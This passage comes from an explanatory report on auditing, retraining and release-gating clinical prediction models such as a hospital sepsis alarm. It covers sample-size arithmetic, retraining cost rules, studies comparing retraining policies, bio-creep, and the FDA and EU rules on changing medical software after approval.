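Suppose doctors at the example hospital read the full records of 200 of the 9,238 patients who had no alert and find no sepsis. If the true rate among these patients is *p*, the chance of finding no cases is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.5%. The review therefore can't rule out a rate of 1.5%, or about 140 missed patients. With 140 missed and 180 caught, the alarm's sensitivity would be only 56%.

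For such results, the highest plausible rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of records. The last column of the table is based on 20 minutes per record.

| Records reviewed, none with sepsis | Highest plausible rate | Patients possibly missed | Doctors' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 280 | 33 hours |
| 200 | 1.5% | 140 | 67 hours |
| 500 | 0.6% | 55 | 167 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 28 | 333 hours |

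A hospital can find more missed cases with the same number of record reviews by choosing which records to review. In the running example, 60 of the 9,700 patients without a sepsis code had unrecognised sepsis. A random sample of 200 of these patients' records would contain about one such case, with a 29% chance of containing none. But all 60 were among the older patients whose sepsis begins with confusion. If the doctors drew the 200 records from that group, they would find about six.

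Reviewers' mistakes matter more when cases are rare. If a doctor wrongly identifies sepsis in 1% of records without it, 200 reviews produce about two false positives, more than the one real case in the random sample. Two doctors should therefore read each record separately, without seeing the alarm's score or the discharge code. The second reading doubles the hours in the table.

Published examples of regular audits are scarce. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of prediction models in use at hospitals and found that few described any ongoing monitoring, so there is little evidence on what regular audits cost or what problems they reveal. Outside medicine, JD.com's experts judged 1,000 fraud cases in detail. They accepted the new system's results far more often than the old one's, although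 its verdicts were no better overall. This difference cast doubt on the company's usual measure.

### Checking against a second outcome

Checking a system against a second outcome takes less work than expert review if that outcome is already on file. Obermeyer and colleagues checked the cost-based score against patients' chronic illnesses in this way. The score's maker could repeat the check on millions of patients because it needed no new reviews.

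Two imperfect records can also be used to estimate how many cases both have missed. Suppose the coders identify 300 patients with sepsis, laboratory records identify 240, and 200 patients are on both lists. The coders have found 200 of the laboratory's 240, or five in six. If they found the same share of all cases, the true total is 300 × 240/200, or 360. The two lists together contain 340 different patients, so both missed 20. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch.

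The calculation requires that neither list contains false cases and that being on one list doesn't make a patient more likely to be on the other. The second condition is hard to meet for sepsis, because doctors who suspect it order more tests and also write the diagnosis that the coders read. The lists then overlap too much, which makes the estimate too low. Death would be a better second outcome because it depends less on the doctor's suspicion. But patients die of many other causes, so if two groups with equal scores differ in deaths, their records need to be reviewed before anyone concludes that the label caused the difference.

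Operators can also check how an alarm performs before anyone acts, the test that exposed flaws in Epic's first sepsis model. A related check counts only the cases that staff were handling badly without the alarm. According to Amusa and colleagues, an outside evaluation of the Epic model found that it flagged 18% of all hospitalised patients but detected only 7% of the sepsis cases that doctors had undertreated, where an alert could have helped most.

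### Results for separate groups

Average performance can hide a failure in one group, but Amusa and colleagues found that only a handful of studies reported results by race, sex or socioeconomic status. Those few found differences in false alert rates and calibration that worsened over time.

Differences between groups are hard to detect partly because the numbers are small. The example hospital measures its alarm's sensitivity on 300 recorded cases a year, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. If it splits these cases into five equal groups, the margin for each is about 12 points, and two groups have to differ by about 17 points to clearly rule out chance. Pooling several years would narrow the margins, but the hospital may have retrained the alarm many times in those years.

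Results by group also can't reveal a biased label on their own. At the example hospital, the codes and the scores both understate the confused older patients' risk by half, so comparing the two would show no error. The hospital also has to check each group using the second outcome or the expert review.

Randomised trials can avoid the label by comparing what happens to patients with and without the alarm. Amusa and colleagues list one trial of a ward warning system, CONCERN, that reported 35.6% lower mortality, and a trial of another digital score that found no change in deaths, intensive care admissions or length of stay. These trials test the alarm and the staff's response together, so finding no change could mean that the alarm predicts the wrong thing or that nobody acted on it. The results also apply only to the version running during the trial, which at the example hospital would be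 out of date within a month.

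## Deciding when to retrain and which updates to release

Each retraining takes staff time and can introduce faults into a working alarm, but without updates a model may go out of date. Operators need a rule for when to retrain and a test that each new version must pass before it goes live.

### The cost of acting and the cost of waiting

Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, treats retraining as a decision under uncertainty. Operators should retrain when

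P(shift) > churn cost / bias cost.

P(shift) is the probability that the process behind the data has really changed. The churn cost is the staff time and computing spent on a needless retraining, plus the risk of releasing a worse model. The bias cost is the damage a stale model's errors do until somebody replaces it.

In Katz's example, retraining costs about $1,000 and each day of stale predictions costs $500. If the next scheduled retraining is ten days away, stale predictions would cost $5,000 by then, so it pays to retrain early when the probability of a shift is above 20%. If the next scheduled retraining is only two days away, the threshold is 100% and the operators should wait.

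A drift test doesn't directly give the probability that a real shift has occurred. Suppose real shifts happen in 2% of months, and a test signals in 80% of months with a shift and 5% of months without one. After a signal, the probability of a real shift is only about 25%. In a month when the laboratory replaces its machines, the probability might be 20% before any test, and the same signal would raise it to 80%. Katz recommends this kind of adjustment, requiring less evidence around known disruptions.

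The rule holds only if retraining removes the whole bias cost. If it removes only a fraction *f*, the threshold must be divided by *f*. Just after a sudden shift, nearly all of the example hospital's twelve months of training data would predate it. If a refit removed only a tenth of the error, the threshold in the ten-day example would be 200%, so retraining wouldn't be worthwhile even if the hospital were certain of the shift.

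A team can estimate *f* before retraining by fitting a small model to recent cases only and comparing it with the model in use. If the small model does clearly better, retraining will probably help. If both do badly, Katz suggests looking for a fault in the indicators, the labels or the software.

The rule also depends on how well the hospital estimates each cost. Engineers' hours are much easier to count than the harm from missed sepsis, but a hospital that leaves out that harm will wait too long to retrain. It should not count errors from a flawed label in the bias cost, because retraining on the same label won't remove them.

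### Planning a whole schedule

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model*, consider a series of such decisions. Cash App's *When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model*, a summary from the payment company where some of the researchers work, gives the cost of a schedule as

total cost = *α* × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the model's expected errors in each period),

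where *α* is the cost of one retraining, measured in the same units as the errors.

The formula has a simple solution if a model's error rises by a constant *d* points a month after each retraining. Retraining every *m* months gives an average monthly cost of *α*/*m* + *d*(*m* − 1)/2, which is smallest when *m* = √(2*α*/*d*). If a retraining costs as much as 8 points of extra error for one month, and the error rises by 1 point a month, the best interval is four months. If retraining became four times as expensive, the best interval would only double.

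Real models decline less evenly, so the researchers' method uses past records to forecast how well the current model and a newly trained one would perform, with a range of uncertainty around each forecast. It then makes a pessimistic estimate, at the 95th percentile, of the total cost with and without retraining, and retrains if doing so gives the lower estimate.

In Regol and colleagues' tests, this method was among the least costly, and misjudging *α* did not make it much worse. No single significance level suits every drift trigger, because a loose trigger did better in the tests when retraining was cheap and a strict one when it was expensive.

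### Do triggers beat fixed schedules?

In the medical studies described earlier, models updated only after a detected fault were better calibrated than models updated more often. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) found nearly the opposite in 3,933 simulated runs. Most runs used artificial streams of 10,000 cases in which the rule linking indicators to labels changed halfway through. Each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times. The table gives average accuracy after the change for a model that stayed fixed between retrainings.

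| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Rule switching back and forth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Retrain when recent errors exceed a limit | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Retrain when ADWIN signals | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The error limit wasted about two-thirds to three-quarters of its retrainings on noise before the rule had changed. ADWIN retrained too little during gradual change, using only 30% of its allowed retrainings. Triggers did better than the schedule only when the rule kept switching, and that advantage was small enough to be due to chance. The schedule also had the highest average accuracy on streams built from real records of network attacks and loans.

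The design favours the schedule, though, because a false alarm does far more damage under a fixed retraining allowance than in a hospital that can retrain again. Every stream also contained a change so large that the old model became almost useless. The kidney-injury model mentioned earlier faced much milder changes over six years, so most of its scheduled retrainings had little to correct and could still add noise.

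Dasari also tested models that adjusted their weights after every case. For these models, no retraining policy did meaningfully better than never retraining. But the simulation supplied each label immediately, while the example hospital waits a month for its codes, so the result is weak evidence about what would happen there. Adjusting after every case would also leave no time to test a new version before nurses relied on it.

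When the delay between starting a retraining and releasing the result lasted 520 cases and the schedule called for a retraining every 500, the software skipped every other one, because it couldn't start a new retraining until the last was finished. If the example hospital needed five weeks to check each version, its monthly schedule would similarly produce a release every two months. With the error limit, however, accuracy after a sudden change was higher with a long delay (72%) than with a short one (49%), because the long delay stopped the software from using up its retrainings too early.

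### When recalibration is enough

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared policies for updating a model, using data on 1.35 million loans. They trained the model on loans from before 2010 to predict default, then tested it on each later year's loans up to 2018. They assumed one retraining costs five times as much as one recalibration.

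| Policy | Average AUROC | Average calibration error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 45 |
| Update when drift and performance cross set limits | 0.641 | 0.032 | 12 |

Yearly recalibration reduced the calibration error almost as much as yearly retraining did, at a fifth of the cost. That would be enough for a lender that needs only accurate default rates, for instance to set aside money for losses. But recalibration left the ranking of applicants as poor as before, so it wouldn't be enough for a lender that uses the score to choose between them. Performance also varied more from year to year with recalibration than with no updates, probably because each year's correction picked up some of the previous year's noise.

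The triggered policy retrained once and recalibrated twice in nine years, and got about 60% of the improvement in AUROC that yearly retraining achieved. (By the paper's cost figures, those three updates total 7, so the 12 probably includes the initial training.) This result somewhat overstates how well the policy works, because the researchers chose its limits using the same years they tested it on. They also assumed that each year's defaults were known in time for the next year's loans, although borrowers can default years after taking out a loan.

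Software can also learn when to retrain. Valli V and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, trained a policy to time updates for a model that predicts flight delays. The policy made about nine updates, compared with nearly sixty on a fixed schedule, and achieved a higher F1 (0.21 against 0.17). F1 combines sensitivity with the share of alerts that are correct. However, about 17.5% of the flights were late, so predicting a delay for every flight would have given an F1 of about 0.30. The model was not much better than guessing under any of the policies, so the study is very weak evidence about when to retrain a useful model.

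Retraining on a modest fixed schedule, with an extra retraining after a large, confirmed change, seems a sensible starting point for the example hospital. Dasari suggested this combination but did not test it.

### Comparing a new version with the current one

*Time-split validation and cross-platform transferability* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol for updating a model that screens bacteria for resistance to carbapenems, a group of powerful antibiotics. Under the protocol, a hospital laboratory in Suining, China, retrains the model every six months, or at once if sensitivity, specificity or either of two other measures falls below a set target. The laboratory releases the new version only if that version's AUROC on recent samples is at least as high as the current version's.

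Chance strongly affects the result of such a gate. The laboratory's 2026 test data contained 75 resistant samples among 633, which gave the AUROC a margin of error of about 0.055 either way. Testing both versions on the same samples removes some of the noise, but if their chance errors have a correlation of 0.75, a new version whose true AUROC is 0.02 lower would still pass about one time in six.

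The AUROC also leaves out the alert threshold. When Li and colleagues chose a threshold using the 2026 samples themselves, the model caught 69% of the resistant ones. With a threshold fixed beforehand on older samples, it caught 49%. A gate should therefore test the complete version, including the threshold it will go live with.

Comparing two versions case by case shows how strong the evidence is that one is better. Suppose the example hospital's current alarm catches 180 of 300 cases of sepsis and a new version catches 186. If the new version catches 18 cases that the old one missed and misses 12 that the old one caught, only those 30 cases distinguish them. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this favorable to the new one would occur about 18% of the time, so the six extra cases are little reason to switch.

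### Silent running, staged release and rollback

In silent running, the new version scores live patients but nobody sees its scores. This is good for finding faults that old records can't reveal, such as a laboratory result that reaches the software too late or in the wrong units. Measuring accuracy takes much longer. The example hospital has about 25 cases of sepsis a month, so after a month the estimate of sensitivity has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

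The current version's alerts also distort the comparison, because cases that staff prevent drop out of the record. In the earlier example, the alarm catches 180 of 300 cases (60%) and staff prevent half of those 180, so it seems to catch only 90 of the 210 cases left on record (43%). A new version that missed all 180 but caught 100 of the other 120 would seem to catch 48% and would look better, although it would catch only 33% of all cases if no one intervened. The hospital has to allow for the treatment that alerts prompt, or test both versions on patients whose doctors saw no score.

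A staged release starts with one ward and adds others if nothing goes wrong. This limits the harm from a bad version and, unlike silent running, shows how staff react to the alerts. But a small stage reveals problems slowly. A ward with a tenth of the hospital's patients gets about one false alert a week. If a new version doubled that, it would take about a month to see a difference that chance couldn't easily explain, and by then the next monthly version would be ready. A hospital that wants to test releases this way has to release new versions less often.

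To roll back to an earlier version, the hospital needs to have kept that version's model, its threshold and the code that prepares its inputs. Rolling back doesn't correct the data collected in the meantime. If a faulty version suppressed alerts for six weeks, or prompted hundreds of unnecessary treatments, those patients' records stay in the training data for a year unless somebody marks or removes them.

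### Test sets that wear out

Testing every version on the same patients makes versions from different years comparable. But each time the hospital uses this test set to pick the best scorer, the scores become slightly less reliable, because a version can score best partly by luck with those particular patients. The hospital can slow this by keeping a second set in reserve and using it only once a year, or avoid it by testing each version on patients who arrived after that version was finished.

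A fixed test set also becomes outdated. *AEGIS*, the system for governing medical AI introduced earlier, includes an example with software that outlines brain tumours on scans. As the researchers added scans from a different group of patients, the software's agreement with experts on each new batch rose from 0.89 to 0.93, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On the fixed test set it fell from 0.74 to 0.70, so the gate rejected the last five versions in a row. Whether that was right depends on whether the hospital would go on treating patients like those in the test set or the new group had replaced them. Operators need results on both old and recent cases to see that they face this choice.

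### Why a flawed label lets flawed updates through

A release gate usually compares the new version's alerts with the same kind of label that the version learned from. If the label is wrong, the gate favours versions that repeat the error. Suppose the example hospital has to choose between version A, which has learned to recognise more of the 60 patients a year whose sepsis staff miss, and version B, which has learned to ignore them. If the label also misses these patients, the gate could favour version B.

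| | Current version | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases caught, of 300 | 180 | 180 | 183 |
| Unrecorded cases caught, of 60 | 12 | 40 | 0 |
| Total alerts | 762 | 790 | 753 |
| Measured sensitivity | 60% | 60% | 61% |
| Measured share of correct alerts | 23.6% | 22.8% | 24.3% |
| True sensitivity | 53% | 61% | 51% |

Version B is better than the current alarm on both measures the hospital can see, so it passes. Version A fails because the gate counts its 28 extra correct alerts as false. More test data would only make the hospital more confident in the wrong choice. The gate can favour version A only if doctors have reviewed at least some cases, including patients without a sepsis code.

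### Bio-creep

Even with perfect labels, a warning system can lose too much sensitivity through a series of updates that each pass the release check. If each new version is allowed to be one percentage point less sensitive than the last, ten updates can lower the example alarm's sensitivity from 60% to 50%. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug is approved for being not much worse than the previous one, without being compared with the original.

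Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied how to decide which updates to release in medical software. They called an update acceptable if neither sensitivity nor specificity fell by more than a set margin and at least one of them improved. The margin lets a manufacturer accept a small loss in one for a gain in the other. They compared six policies in simulations with a margin of 5 points.

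- **Blind:** approve everything.
- **Fixed:** keep the first version forever.
- **Baseline:** approve a version if a test shows that it is acceptable compared with the original.
- **Reset:** approve it if it is acceptable compared with the version in use.
- **BAC:** approve it only if it is acceptable compared with every version approved so far, under a limit on the expected number of bad approvals in a given period.
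- **BABR:** make the same comparisons, but allow more tests after versions that have proved to be real improvements.

In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on either sensitivity or specificity and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one version to the next. Each step was acceptable by itself, but every two steps lowered both measures by 1.25 points. Under Reset, both ended up significantly below where they had started. BAC and BABR limited the decline because they also compared each proposal with the older, better versions.

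In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Baseline did worst here, and was hardly better than approving everything, because it compares each new version with the original rather than the current one. If updates have raised the example alarm's sensitivity from 60% to 75%, a version that catches only 56% is still within 5 points of the original. Reset had the best average performance because it approved real improvements sooner than BAC and BABR did.

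A larger test set does not prevent bio-creep. Suppose a new version is 2.5 points less sensitive than the current one, and the hospital has to show with 95% confidence that the loss is under 5 points. With 300 cases of sepsis and the same correlation of 0.75 between the versions' errors, the new version passes about a third of the time. With 3,000 cases it passes 99% of the time, because the loss is within the margin. To prevent bio-creep, the hospital has to change what it compares the new version with, or shrink the margin.

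Feng, Emerson and Simon designed BAC and BABR for a population that doesn't change. They advise against relying on these policies when drift keeps altering which of two versions is better, because past comparisons are then a poor basis for predicting which will do better in the future. The policies also need accurate labels for newly arrived patients. They therefore protect well against slow decline caused by the updates themselves, but not against drift or a wrong target.

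### Eleven rounds of AEGIS

The sepsis trial of *AEGIS* tested a gate with several limits, using records of 20,336 intensive care patients from one hospital. The researchers set aside 4,067 of these patients as a permanent test set. After each retraining, the software made one of four decisions about the new version.

- **Reject** if sensitivity was below 65%.
- **Send to clinical review** if sensitivity was below 66%, specificity was below 60%, or sensitivity was more than 1.5 points below the first version's 72.3%.
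- **Approve with extra monitoring** if between 30% and 70% of the indicators had drifted.
- **Approve** otherwise.

Separately, the software used the newest patients' data to check the version already in use. It raised an alarm if that version did badly on those patients or if more than 90% of the indicators had drifted.

| Round | New data | Sensitivity | Specificity | Decision on new version | Alarm about version in use |
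|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Patients from the same hospital | 72–75% | 93% | Approve | No |
| 6 | Patients from another hospital | 80.9% | 88.1% | Approve with monitoring | No |
| 7 | Clean batch, contaminated training data | 70.2% | 95.0% | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 patients with extreme readings | 69.7% | 95.6% | Approve | Yes |
| 9 | Clean batch | 82.4% | 85.6% | Approve | No |
| 10 | 25,000 records with corrupted readings and labels | 42.8% | 99.9% | Reject | Yes |

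Keeping the two checks separate is useful. In round 8, the software approved the new version and warned about the old one, which would give a hospital a reason to switch sooner. In round 10, neither version was safe to use, so rollback alone would not have helped.

The results also expose some weaknesses. The software approved the round 8 version even though it was less sensitive than the one sent to review in round 7, apparently because the software set aside the comparison with the first version when the alarm sounded. In round 9, the rate of false alerts among patients without sepsis was 14%, twice the first version's 7%, but still far from the specificity limit. At the example hospital, that increase would mean about 750 more false alerts a year. In round 10, the new version missed more than half of all cases, but a gate that checked only AUROC and allowed a small drop would have released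 it, because its AUROC was still 0.912, barely below the first version's 0.922.

*AEGIS* also adds new data to the training set whatever the decision about the model. After round 10, the corrupted batch made up just over half of the training data, so the next version would have learned from it too.

The researchers chose the limits for illustration and built rounds 6 to 10 to produce particular decisions, so the trial shows that the software follows its rules but not whether those rules protect patients. The model also used readings from each patient's entire stay in intensive care, as well as the length of the stay, so it recognised sepsis after the fact instead of warning of it. In a separate test on real differences between two hospitals, the drift check never raised a false alarm, but it needed batches of about 500 patients to detect them reliably.

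### What the law allows

For a long time the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved only locked medical software, and each significant change needed a new review. In 2019 it proposed letting manufacturers describe future changes in advance. It issued final guidance on these "predetermined change control plans" in 2024, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. *AEGIS* follows a version from August 2025. The guidance isn't legally binding, but once the FDA authorises a plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new submission.

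*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper on surgical technology, lists the three parts of a plan: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them with acceptance criteria, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes how Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, was updated under such a plan. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity on patients whose data had not been used to train it. It also had to be no worse than the previous version, within a margin, in separate groups of patients. These two requirements combine the comparisons in Baseline and Reset, so they protect against more than either comparison would alone.

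*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a plan for only 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (17%), and 15 of those 28 were in radiology. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* reports a total of 1,614 authorisations by June 2026. A plan only permits changes, so neither count shows how many devices have changed in use.

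Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after sale to eliminate feedback loops from biased outputs, or reduce them as far as possible. It doesn't prescribe a method such as hold-out groups. Under Article 43(4), changes that the provider fixed in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as a "substantial modification", so they don't require a new assessment. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan.

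These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Makers of medical software must also satisfy the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, which has no equivalent of the American plans. *AEGIS* points out that it remains unclear which changes count as substantial.

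### Locked or continuously learning systems

The main argument for locking is that test results apply only to the version tested. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* raises the concern that an algorithm that keeps learning could diverge from the one the FDA reviewed. Locking a system also gives staff time to learn how it behaves, and its errors stay the same long enough for somebody to study them. Feng, Emerson and Simon add that manufacturers have sometimes changed products mainly to sell a supposedly improved version, or to make it harder for competitors to compare their own products with it.

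*Predetermined Change Control Plans* argues that a single approval doesn't suit software whose data keep changing. The white paper on surgical technology warns that without change plans, reviews would delay improvements that could benefit patients. A hospital also keeps changing after its model is locked. The loan model that nobody updated ranked borrowers noticeably worse than a retrained one, even though its code hadn't changed.

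The change plans are a compromise, but closer to locking than their name may suggest, because they permit a series of locked versions, each with its own test, instead of a model that adjusts after every patient. That seems right for most warning systems. Labels usually arrive too late for constant learning to help much, and a wrong or distorted label does less damage when someone has time to check what the new version learned from it. Continuous learning makes more sense where accurate labels arrive within minutes and mistakes do little harm, as in predicting clicks on advertisements.
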